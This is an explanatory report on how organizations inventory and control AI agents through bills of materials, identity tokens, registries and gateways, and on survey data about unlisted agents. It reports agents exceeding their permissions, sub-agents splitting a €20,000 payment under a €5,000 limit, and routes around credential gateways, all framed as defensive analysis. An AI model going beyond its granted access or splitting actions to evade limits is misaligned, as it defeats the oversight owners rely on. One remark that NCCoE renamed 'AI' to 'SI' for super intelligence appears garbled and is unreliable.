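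Zhou and colleagues are more optimistic. They ran Syft and Trivy on lock files from 2,414 projects in four languages and concluded that lock files make the generators accurate and consistent. They attribute earlier disagreements to ambiguous input. Their conclusion fits Syft's perfect score on Rust but not its result on JavaScript. Prado and colleagues note that Zhou's team excluded JavaScript because the versions of the tools available then produced empty SBOMs for it. A lock file therefore seems necessary, but people also need to agree on what the SBOM should cover.

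Agents often lack even a lock file. Many use skills, which are packages of instructions and code that a user adds to an agent, for example to read a particular kind of invoice. According to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), developers publish skills without lock files, even though the agent's software runs a skill's commands with the user's privileges. Syft or Trivy could easily return an empty list for such a skill.

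### What an ordinary SBOM leaves out of an agent

A perfect SBOM for the invoice agent would list requests, urllib3 and every other library. It wouldn't show that the agent can pay suppliers, since a program could use the same libraries to fetch a weather forecast. It would also omit the model, the prompt, the bank key and the payment limit. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the similar example of a browser library, which doesn't show whether an agent can send email without approval.

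*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that an MCP server gives an agent the names, descriptions and parameters of its tools, and that these affect which tools the agent calls. Two servers could run the same package and still offer different tools, so a bill that lists only packages would miss the difference. The paper proposes a bill that records the tools' names, descriptions and parameters alongside the installed package.

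In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) published a format for agent bills and a program that checks whether a file conforms to it. This check is useful, but it does not test accuracy. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that SBOM generators filled in every field that the SPDX and CycloneDX standards require while getting much of the software wrong, and an agent bill could pass Chu's check and be just as inaccurate.

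### Bills for models, data and skills

An AI bill of materials covers a model and the data that went into it. SPDX and CycloneDX files can already refer to datasets and models, but *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither format lets outsiders verify which data and code produced a model. In the system it proposes, developers hash and sign each dataset, each piece of code and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and link each record to its inputs. A buyer who later learns that someone tampered with a dataset can follow the links to the models that used it. The paper compares its system with other formats on design alone, without measurements.

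Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested an AI bill of materials in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*. They extended CycloneDX with fields for the model's hash, training data, run-time settings and outputs, and wrote software that records the model's state before, during and after a run. They report 96.2% precision in matching components to known vulnerabilities. But their test case was a model that predicts cancer outcomes, and it didn't choose tools or hold credentials as an agent does.

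Skills need their own list because users can install them from strangers. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a campaign in early 2026 that placed hundreds of malicious skills on one marketplace. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, lists an installation's skills in CycloneDX format and produces a lock file for them. It also checks whether a skill's code could access anything the skill does not declare.

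SkillFortify raised no false alarms in a test on 540 skills, half of them malicious. Its reported scores imply that it caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones. Bhardwaj reports that the tool's analysis of how information flows through a skill caught nothing that simple pattern matching had missed. Many of the malicious samples came from known attacks, so the tool might do worse on new attacks.

A list of installed skills also doesn't show which ones the agent used. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes a bill of materials for a single run, which records the skills available to the agent and the ones it activated. If the invoice agent has ten skills and pays the wrong supplier, an investigator could use this record to find the skill involved. The company has to connect installation records, settings and logs to produce it, and this adds to the cost.

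### AgentRiskBOM: recording declared authority

AgentRiskBOM is a structured form for recording what an agent may do. It refers to other bills of materials for libraries and model history, and adds fields for tools, autonomy, credentials, memory, approval steps, contact with other agents, and logs. Dutta and Moharir completed it for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and the coding assistant Aider.

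Researchers compared AgentRiskBOM with other kinds of bill of materials on 16 types of information, such as credential scope and approval steps. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, against 1 for an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM), 1.5 for an AI bill and 2 for a machine-learning bill. They also wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories and checked whether each kind of bill had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. AgentRiskBOM had them for every applicable category, while SBOM-like records had them for 10.5% and AI-bill-like records for 20.9%.

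These scores were close to guaranteed, because Dutta and Moharir chose the 16 types of information and designed the form to hold them. The comparison shows that other bills have no place for details such as the scope of a bank key, but not that people will enter the scope correctly.

In another test, they made 33 changes to the completed forms, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. A program that compares versions of the forms found all 33 and classified each correctly. This would be useful to a company that requires a new form before every release. But the program can't detect a change that isn't recorded on the form, such as somebody raising the invoice agent's limit at the bank.

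Dutta and Moharir also scored each agent's risk. Seven of the 13 combined high autonomy with powerful tools. A second formula ranked the agents in a similar order (a correlation of 0.73), but the two formulas gave the same risk label to only 46% of them. Dutta and Moharir therefore recommend using the scores to decide what to review first, not to certify agents. They acknowledge that large companies' agents may need other fields, that their scenarios don't test whether an attack would work, and that the form depends on accurate declarations.

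### AgentFlow: reading an agent's connections from code

AgentFlow reads an agent's source code without running it, so it doesn't need declarations. Programmers often build agents with frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI, which let them define an agent in a few lines that name its model, prompt and tools. A conventional code analyzer treats these lines as ordinary function calls and misses what they mean. In *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for 143 such constructs in five frameworks.

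AgentFlow finds the lines that define agents and tools, traces each name back to its definition, and joins the results into a graph. For the invoice agent, an arrow would run from the agent to the payment tool. If the code required a person's approval, the arrow would pass through an approval step. Other arrows show where information can go, such as from the agent into shared memory and then to a second agent. The bill lists each agent in the graph with its prompt, model, tools, memory and any connected agents.

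Wang, Hou and colleagues collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub and compared AgentFlow with three existing tools on a sample of 100. AgentFlow listed 784 agents, Drako's tool 141, Cisco's 17 and Trusera's none. Trusera's tool listed the most items overall, 3,615, but most were models, software packages and similar entries. AgentFlow also listed 1,008 relationships, such as which agent can use which tool, while Cisco's tool listed 22, mostly between agents and models. Drako's and Trusera's tools didn't link agents to their parts.

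The SBOM studies show that a longer list isn't necessarily a better one. Two of AgentFlow's researchers checked its bills against the code, but the paper gives no error rate, so it is unclear how many of the 784 agents were listed by mistake.

The paper does give error rates for a related task, finding places where text in a prompt could influence a powerful tool. AgentFlow reported such risks in 238 of the 5,399 projects, or 4.4%. The researchers checked 100 reports by hand and judged 73 to be correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, AgentFlow had traced the information correctly but treated a fairly harmless tool, such as a calculator or a read-only database query, as dangerous. The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk, and found nine missed risks. Some of the missed risks were in agents that chose their tools while running or used custom code that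 the rules didn't cover.

Wang, Hou and colleagues list several other limits. The graph contains everything the code appears to permit, including actions the agent may never take. AgentFlow covers only Python and five frameworks, which change often, so its rules need regular updates. The researchers also excluded agents built with low-code tools and finished products such as Claude Code. Without the low-code agents, a company's inventory would be incomplete.

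### A bill for the invoice-paying agent

AgentFlow couldn't read the original invoice agent, which the finance systems team built with a low-code tool. Suppose the team rebuilds it in Python with a supported framework and connects it to the finance system through an MCP server. Its bill might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries | requests 2.32.3, urllib3 2.2.2 and others | Code, with a lock file |
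| Instructions | Prompt, version 7, and its hash | Code |
| Model requested | Supplier, model name and version | Code |
| Connected tools | Mailbox reader, finance-system server, bank payment interface | Code |
| Other agents it can start | One, which looks up tax numbers | Code |
| Approval step | A person approves payments above €5,000 | Code |
| Model in use | Version reported in the supplier's responses | Running system |
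| Tools the finance server offers | Read supplier records; read orders | Running system |
| Live credentials | One mailbox token, one finance-system account, one bank key | Running system |
| Live permissions | At the bank: pay existing suppliers up to €5,000, and more with approval | Running system |
| Recent activity | Tools called in the past 30 days | Running system |
| Purpose | Match invoices to orders and pay those that agree | Declaration |
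| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Declaration |
| Sensitivity of data | Supplier bank details are confidential | Declaration |
| Accepted risk | Finance director allows payments up to €5,000 without approval | Declaration |

The €5,000 limit appears three times because the code, the bank and the finance director could each have a different figure. An approval step in the code doesn't restrict what the bank key allows, and neither does a limit written in the prompt.

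The third column also depends on how developers build the agent. If they store the prompt in a database and load it when the agent starts, nobody can read it from the code. The same is true of tools that the agent selects as it runs. No software can replace the declarations, since somebody has to decide who is responsible for the agent.

### Whether a list of parts is enough

The main objection to bills of materials for agents is that a list of parts reveals little about how an agent behaves or what its credentials allow, and an overseer needs to know both. Dutta and Moharir reply that behavioral tests serve a different purpose, because a benchmark measures what an agent did on chosen tasks, while a bill describes the particular version that a company is about to connect to its bank.

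This is a reasonable answer about behavior. AgentFlow's graph can show that the text of an invoice can influence a payment, even though it can't predict whether the invoice agent will pay a fraudulent bill. A reviewer can act on that finding before anything goes wrong. The answer works less well for permissions, because AgentRiskBOM relies on people to declare them and AgentFlow reads only the code.

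One proposed remedy is a digital signature, which lets a reader check who issued a bill and whether anyone has altered it since. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues warn that without signatures an attacker could change a bill or add a malicious component unnoticed. But if the company signs a bill that gives the bank limit as €5,000 and an administrator later raises the limit to €50,000, the signature will still be valid even though the bill is wrong. Safronov and colleagues likewise caution that "trusted" components in their system aren't necessarily secure.

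Attestation goes further, with signed statements about how a component was built or what state it is in. Safronov and colleagues' system compares the code, weights and settings in use with the signed versions, which would expose a swapped model. This works for files the company holds. If the company rents its model, only the supplier can hash the weights, so the company has to rely on the supplier's statement. The useful statement about the payment limit would come from the bank.

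The remaining proposal is to update the bill while the software runs. In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) argue that a static SBOM can't capture changes in the running environment. Their software records dependencies during execution and adds the changes to the bill. They report that it captures these dependencies better than established tools for reproducing computations, with little extra computation. They tested it on data-analysis workloads, though a similar system for agents could presumably record a new model version or a new tool from an MCP server.

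Watching an agent run still reveals only the permissions it uses. If the invoice agent never tries to pay more than €5,000, its logs look the same whether the bank's limit is €5,000 or there is no limit. To record the agent's actual permissions, the software that regenerates the bill would have to query the settings of the bank and every other system the agent can reach. Neither the AgentRiskBOM nor the AgentFlow study compared its records with live permissions, so their results don't show how often the two differ.

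## Agent identity systems and registries inside organizations

A bill of materials can list an agent's tools, but the services behind those tools, such as a bank or a finance system, control what the agent can do with them. Identity systems let these services check which agent is making a request, and for whom, before acting on it. Companies already run such systems for employees and for ordinary software. Security teams use the term "non-human identities" for the software's accounts, keys and tokens.

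An identity system needs its own list of the agents allowed to receive credentials. If every service rejected agents not on this list, the list would seem to give the company a complete inventory without a search. Whether this works depends on how agents prove their identity and how many other ways they can gain access.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer moves its bank key out of the invoice agent and into a payment gateway, an internal service that sends instructions to the bank for the company's agents. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls this credential separation. A custodian holds the credential, checks what the agent may do and carries out the operation itself, so the agent has no key to leak. An accounts clerk then asks the agent to pay a supplier's bill of €3,200.

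The finance systems team enrolled the agent in the company's registry months earlier, recording its owner, its purpose and the systems it needs. The registry assigned the agent a lasting name, spiffe://manufacturer/agents/invoice.

When a copy of the agent starts on Monday, it has to show that it is the program with that name. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for identifying running programs. An identity server checks details such as which machine and cloud account the new process runs on, and issues a signed certificate if they match the enrolment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends certificates that last only minutes and renew automatically, so that a stolen one soon expires.

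The certificate identifies the agent but not the person it is working for. OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program limited access to a service without handing over a password, can fill this gap. The clerk signs in and approves the task, and the company's login server issues a token to the agent. Its contents might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "manufacturer-login",
  "sub": "clerk-207",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://manufacturer/agents/invoice" },
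  "aud": "payment-gateway",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "supplier_payment",
      "max_amount": "5000 EUR",
      "payees": "existing_suppliers" }
  ],
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796634600
}
```

Here "sub" is the clerk, "act" is the agent acting for the clerk, and "aud" is the only service that should accept the token. The last two numbers are the issue and expiry times in seconds, ten minutes apart. The detailed limits in the middle use an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, where an older token might have had only the word "payments". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes adding the task, the permitted tools and network destinations, and a budget.

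The agent sends the payment request and the token to the gateway, which checks the signature and the expiry time. The gateway should also check that the sender is the agent named in the token, because anyone who has an ordinary "bearer" token can use it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on identity for agents, recommends protocols such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which also require the sender to prove that it holds a matching secret key.

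Next, the gateway compares the request with the permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that a system should check every action against both the agent's identity and the authority it has inherited from others at that moment. The bill is under €5,000 and comes from an existing supplier, so the gateway pays it. It would hold a bill for €8,000 until a person approved it. NIST warns that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" automatically.

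The gateway then logs the clerk, the agent, the running copy, the amount and the decision.

To stop an agent, its owner disables its registry entry, and the identity server then stops issuing it certificates. Tokens the agent already holds may work until they expire, unless the gateway also checks a list of revoked tokens. If the tokens last another ten minutes, an agent making 300 payments a minute could make 3,000 more. Shared agents need finer control because a company may want to withdraw one clerk's authority without stopping work for everyone else. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that maintains a shared agent's access as long as at least one independent authorization for it remains valid.

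### NIST's plan to demonstrate agent identity

Existing standards cover most of these steps, but few companies have combined them for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published in February, proposes to show how to do this. It comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security systems from commercial products.

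The project would look at how to tell agents apart from people, grant and enforce agents' rights, link each agent to the user who delegated a task, attribute logged actions to the agent, and trace the prompts and data behind those actions. Besides OAuth and SPIFFE, the candidate standards include SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), which companies use to create, update and remove accounts across many systems. SCIM would help retire the original invoice agent, whose credentials were stored in three places.

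Booth and colleagues suggested everyday office work, security analysis, and software development as settings for the demonstration. They planned to finish with a practice guide detailed enough for others to replicate the demonstration. They limited this first effort to agents inside enterprises and excluded outside agents from untrusted sources. This makes the project more manageable, but a bank that receives requests from other companies' agents would get little help from it.

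The concept paper is part of a wider program, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched on February 17, 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the Initiative will support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST invited comments on the concept paper and responses to a separate CAISI request for information on agent security as ways to shape the Initiative. None of this binds companies, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence supervisors and procurement rules.

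The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a talk by NIST. Several respondents argue in published comments that the paper's idea of identity is too narrow. In *NIST and AI agents*, DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026) present the password company 1Password's view that agent identity involves separate problems, including identification, enrolment and authentication. Kotz, at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, reports that two industry coalitions asked for durable logs that clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did. In *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, Astral (2026) supported the focus on enterprises but wanted the project to add decentralized identifiers, a web standard for identities.

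The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without evidence that it behaves safely, and that agents should need a safety certificate before they can act in sensitive settings. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) instead uses one credential for who is acting and with what authority, and a separate profile for how reliable the agent is. Separating identity from reliability seems better, because a company also has to be able to recognize, log and stop an agent that has failed its safety tests.

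Progress since then has consisted mostly of documents. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (it now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"), announces a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. NIST has also begun a blog series. *Back to the Future* drew on the comments to criticize five habits: sharing passwords with agents, giving them long-lived keys, granting them overly broad access, running them under employees' local accounts, and relying too much on human approval. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. In September, NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes them as covering how agencies and cloud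 providers issue, verify and revoke tokens. The demonstration is still being planned.

Readers of *Back to the Future* raised a problem that better tokens only partly solve. One commenter pointed out that after a company authorizes an agent, the agent may switch tools, delegate work or find another route to its goal, so the task could drift from what the user wanted even if each permission is valid. Another wrote that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does there. If a fraudulent invoice for €3,200 carries an existing supplier's name, all the checks in the example would succeed.

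One partial answer is to tie the authorization to a specific transaction. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which users sign mandates linked to the contents of a transaction. If a clerk signed for only one payment to one supplier, any damage would be limited to that payment. But the clerk would then have to sign for every invoice, so the agent would save much less work.

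### Who issues the identity, and what it covers

Designers disagree about what should carry an identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources and distinguished four kinds of identity. A model's identity comes from its trained weights, an agent's from its configuration (prompt, tools and so on), and a workload's from the specific running process. A delegated identity records what a person or organization has authorized, and a model, agent or workload can carry one. In the walk-through, the registry entry described the agent, the certificate identified a workload, and the token held the delegation.

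*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the same confusion at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, where participants discussed whether OAuth's client identifiers refer to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Flanagan also warns of a privacy risk if an agent uses one identifier everywhere, because different services could combine their records and work out what its user is trying to do. Auditors want records that are easy to link, so the company has to decide who may link them.

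*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) sets out a framework for identifiers like those in *Visibility into AI Agents*. Each identifier is attached to an individual instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and the companies that deploy these systems could issue them. Chan considers identifiers most justified where a system could have large effects, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people.

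Authenticated delegation focuses on linking an agent to its user. According to *Provable Authority*, the approach adds agent-specific credentials to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, so that an auditor can trace an agent's authority to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by Tobin South and colleagues, as showing that this is feasible with existing web architecture. South's later white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, also discusses harder cases, such as agents that delegate to other agents or act for several users at once.

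Agent Cards are meant to help agents find one another. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent's operator publishes a card, a small file listing the agent's address and abilities. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that these cards are self-declared, so a malicious agent can claim abilities it lacks or imitate a reputable service. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) reports that a search of 36.1 million internet domains found only 310 cards, or about one per 116,000 domains. An outside search can't reach companies' internal networks, so this count is weak evidence of how many companies use cards there.

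Naming services are meant to make such claims easier to trust. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a central root that lists trusted registries but not individual agents, so the root can't be used to check whether a registry has left any agents out. Software called a resolver copies agent records from the trusted registries and uses them to answer searches. The paper includes a test of registration and discovery on Alibaba Cloud's agent platform.

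The NANDA index (Networked AI Agents in a Decentralized Architecture) works across several protocols. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (Wang, Raskar and colleagues, 2025) describes its records, called AgentFacts. Companies, consortia or certification bodies sign the claims in these records and can revoke them. A buyer could require a certificate from a known authority instead of relying on the agent's own description. The paper's example is a sales team whose agents collect product news and prepare quotes for customers.

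The best figures on a working registry come from ERC-8004, a public scheme for registering agents on a blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) counted about 90,000 registrations on one chain, 51,000 on another and 32,000 on Ethereum by May 13, 2026. About 57% of them had a valid registration file (83.3%, 26.9% and 29.3% on the three chains, in that order). Many of the others appear to be placeholders. A company that counted entries in a registry like this could greatly overestimate how many agents are running.

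Cloud and identity companies sell registries for use inside organizations. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Google Cloud's Vertex AI Agent Engine gives each agent its own identity and ties that identity to a trusted runtime environment, so that agents can't reuse stolen credentials. An extension to the Model Context Protocol lets a company's login system control which tools an agent may use for a given employee. Otsuka and colleagues report that HashiCorp's Vault, which stores secrets, can now issue SPIFFE identities, and that Saviynt manages human, machine and privileged accounts on one platform. They found that no product covered all of enrolment, runtime permissions and accountability for behavior, and that the products use incompatible credentials.

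| Design | Who issues the identity | What it covers | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI systems | The deployer | One instance, such as a chat session | Proposal |
| Authenticated delegation | A login provider, on the user's authority | The link between a user, an agent and its permissions | Argument that existing web standards can support it |
| Agent Cards | Whoever runs the agent | An address and claimed abilities | 310 public cards on 36.1 million domains |
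| Trusted root and resolvers | A registry on the root's list | A name, with an address, certificates and claimed abilities | Test on one cloud platform |
| NANDA index | Companies, consortia or certification bodies | Keys and signed claims about an agent | Worked example |
| ERC-8004 | Whoever registers the agent on a blockchain | A ledger entry and a registration file | About 173,000 entries, 57% with a valid file |
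| Google Cloud's agent identities | Google Cloud | An agent in a trusted running environment | Commercial product |

Only the second and last of these designs are directly part of deciding whether an agent gets access. The others mainly help people or agents find an agent and learn about it, though a service could require them.

### The case for a registry that controls access

A company that can't find all its agents may still control the systems they need. An invoice agent, for example, needs invoices, supplier records and a way to pay. If the company gives credentials for these only to registered agents, and every service accepts only those credentials, unregistered agents can't pay suppliers, so the registry will include every agent that does.

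A registry built into the identity system has advantages over asking about agents or searching for them. An agent can't reach the bank unless it is registered, so the manager in the earlier example has no reason to hide it. The registry also works for agents that last only an hour, because the identity system records each one when it requests a certificate. The agent's owner can use the same registry entry to cut off its access.

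The approach has wide support. NIST reports that enterprises and identity vendors agree that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. But the argument shows only that the registry includes every agent that uses the gateway. Suppose 100 agents pay the manufacturer's suppliers. Seventy use the gateway, 20 use employees' logins on the bank's website, and 10 use an old bank key that nobody revoked. The gateway's records will show that every agent making payments is registered, but the registry covers only 70 of the 100.

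### Ways around the gate

The most obvious problem is agents that use a person's login. NIST reports that employees commonly share their credentials with agents, and that many companies run agents on employees' computers under local accounts, which makes a central identity list hard to maintain. Such an agent could be running on an employee's laptop without the registry showing anything unusual.

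Companies can respond by confining local agents to a sandbox, a restricted environment in which they can reach only certain files and services. The FIDO Alliance, a group that develops login standards, is working on credentials for agents that link to a user's identity, though NIST says this work is at an early stage. Convenience probably matters as much as these measures. A commenter from the software company Atsign observed that people adopt these shortcuts because they are the fastest way to get an agent working. A strict policy won't be enough if enrolling an agent takes longer than lending it a password.

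Shared keys cause a similar problem among programs. If three agents use the same finance-system key, the registry may list only one of them while the finance system accepts requests from all three. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for the share of organizations that run agents on shared keys. A gateway can help by keeping the key and requiring a separate token from each agent. The company must then replace the old key, or agents that have a copy will bypass the gateway. Some outside services may accept only a static key, in which case only the gateway can tell the company's agents apart.

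A supplier's agents usually belong to the supplier's own identity system. Suppose a travel company uses ten agents to book trips for a manufacturer's staff, all through one connection to the manufacturer's calendar. The manufacturer's registry has a single entry for the travel company, so if one agent misbehaves, the manufacturer can stop it only by cutting off all ten. The contract could require a separate credential for each agent, but the manufacturer would still depend on the travel company to assign them honestly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* adds that platforms increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in its own format, which makes them harder to match.

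NANDA and the root-and-resolver design try to solve this by having organizations recognize one another's issuers. Hushmesh is developing an alternative, and a person from Hushmesh who read NIST's post objected that each agent also depends on the operators, key management and infrastructure of whoever runs it, and that these dependencies accumulate when agents from several organizations work together. Even one organization can struggle to agree on a single system. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies.

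Sub-agents make the count of agents unreliable. At the end of the month, the invoice agent might start four copies of itself under one name, each with a token for payments up to €5,000. Together they could pay a €20,000 bill in four parts without any person seeing it. SPIFFE can tell the copies apart, but that doesn't stop the combined payment. *Provable Authority* proposes checking a shared total as well as the limit for each transaction, and reserving the amount before issuing a single-use credential. With a shared limit of €5,000 for each bill, the second copy's request would fail.

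Another problem arises when the agent delegates a task, such as looking up tax numbers, to a helper. The helper only needs permission to read one database, but if the agent passes on its own token, the helper can also pay suppliers. Each handover should narrow the permissions. OAuth manages a single handover well, according to Otsuka and colleagues, but no deployed standard lets a service verify a longer chain of handovers. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to carry the original authorization through a series of agents and reduce it at each step. Until services can check such chains, a company can require the agent to request a new token for every helper, though this adds traffic and entries to manage.

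An identity can stay the same while the agent behind it changes. Suppose the finance systems team replaces the invoice agent's model and rewrites its prompt. The agent still runs on the same machine and in the same cloud account, so the identity server issues the usual certificate. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". A hardware identity has the same weakness. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an IETF draft that isn't an adopted standard, proposes tying identities to security chips because software can't fake them. But the chip would stay the same after a change of prompt.

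A stricter system could calculate the identifier from the agent's definition. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* describes a directory service, AGNTCY, that identifies each definition by a hash of its contents, so any edit produces a new identifier. If the gateway accepted only approved hashes, an edited agent would lose access until somebody reviewed the new version. A team that edits its prompt every week would need 52 approvals a year, and might be tempted to keep the real instructions in a file outside the definition. The hash also wouldn't change if the model's supplier updated the model under the same name, or if an MCP server began offering another tool.

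The payment limit is more robust. The gateway blocks unapproved payments above €5,000 whatever model or prompt the agent uses, provided that the agent has no other route to the bank. The registry's record of this limit can therefore be accurate even when its description of the agent is wrong.

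## What surveys of security staff report about unlisted agents

A registry that controls credentials can still miss agents, and many companies have no such registry. Much of the published data on this comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that issues guidance on cloud security. Between September 2025 and March 2026, it surveyed IT and security staff at least five times, each for a different security company.

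| Sponsor | What the sponsor sells | When people answered | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | Identity management across several clouds | September–October 2025 | 285 |
| Zenity | Discovery and security of AI agents | September and November 2025 | 445 |
| Aembit | Access control for agents and other software | January 2026 | 228 |
| Token Security | Discovery and control of agents and other non-human identities | January 2026 | 418 |
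| Anjuna | Protection and control of running software | January–March 2026 | 340, on financial firms |

Strata, Zenity, Aembit and Token Security each paid for their survey and helped write the questionnaire.

### Registries, owners and shared accounts

The Strata survey dealt most directly with inventories. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 21% of respondents' organizations kept a real-time registry of their agents and 32% kept records that weren't real-time. Another 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none, and 9% of respondents didn't know.

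A "real-time" list changes quickly but can still leave out many agents. A platform may add each new agent to its own list within seconds and have no record of those that staff build elsewhere. Many organizations also seem to keep several lists. Asked where they maintained their registry, 60% of respondents named a custom or standalone database, 42% an identity provider, 34% an internal service registry and 17% an outside agent platform. These shares total 153%, so some respondents named more than one place.

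Some organizations may have lacked a registry because they had no agents to list. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 40% of organizations in the same survey had agents in production and another 31% were testing them. If everyone answered the registry question, and only organizations in those two groups had real-time registries, the share of those groups with one would be 21/71, or about 30%.

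In the Zenity survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and 34% put the share between 26% and 50%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). The survey also found that 54% of organizations had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. That range is hard to use because it groups companies that have one such agent with companies that have a hundred. An unsanctioned agent also isn't necessarily unlisted, since a security team may list an agent that it wants to shut down.

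In Zenity's survey, agents had exceeded their intended permissions in 53% of organizations, while 8% of respondents said this never happened. Zenity's chief executive described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never". The survey supports a figure of more than half, and doesn't show that violations are routine in the remaining organizations.

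In the Aembit survey, 68% of organizations couldn't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. A likely reason, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), is that 43% ran agents on shared service accounts and 31% let them use people's identities, although 52% used identities meant for software. Login records are therefore a weak check on many of these organizations' inventories.

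Responsibility for agents' identity and access also varied among organizations in the Aembit survey. Security teams led in 28% of them, developers in 21%, IT in 19% and identity-management teams in 9%. A third of organizations didn't know how often they replaced their agents' credentials, yet 57% expressed moderate or high confidence in how they limited agents' identities.

Organizations seem to be worse at retiring agents than at enrolling them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the report on the Token Security survey, found that 59% of organizations clearly documented what their agents were for and 68% reviewed the agents' permissions. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and only 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. Surveys are fairly good at finding out whether a company has such a process, because a security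 manager usually knows, but they are less good at finding out whether anybody follows it.

### Finding an unknown agent

The most quoted result also comes from the Token Security survey. Although 68% of respondents reported high visibility into their agents, 82% had found a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once.

In the survey behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), respondents reported whether they had discovered "at least one AI agent or workflow" in the past year that security or IT hadn't known about. Their answers therefore concern agents that had already been discovered. The report's wording is closer to the survey question than the headline of the alliance's press release, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), or The Paypers' statement that most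 enterprises "are running undiscovered AI agents".

The headline presented a discovery from some point in the past year as a present condition, although the company might have listed the agent or switched it off the same day. It also dropped the word "workflow", which could cover a fixed script that no language model directs. On Token Security's website, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) keeps the past tense but adds that the agents were "operating without governance oversight".

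The Alliance treats the 68% and the 82% as a mismatch between perception and reality. At least half of the respondents must have given both answers (68 + 82 − 100 = 50), but they weren't necessarily contradicting themselves. A company that searches every week will keep finding unknown agents, yet it has better grounds for confidence than a company that never looks, which would be among the 18% that found nothing.

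The 82% also does not indicate how many agents remain unlisted. Suppose every company runs 300 agents, lists 297 of them, and has a 50% chance of finding each of the other three. About 88% of companies would find at least one. If every company instead listed only 150 of its 300 agents and searched so little that it had a 1% chance of finding each unlisted one, about 78% would find at least one. The survey results would be similar, although the inventories would cover 99% of agents in the first case and 50% in the second.

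In Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), chief executive Itamar Apelblat says that security leaders often first answer yes when asked about visibility, then change their answer as the conversation goes deeper. They can see the agents the company has approved, but may miss coding agents on employees' own machines or automations that staff built for themselves. Apelblat has a product to sell, but his explanation for the high confidence is plausible, since approved agents are the easiest to find.

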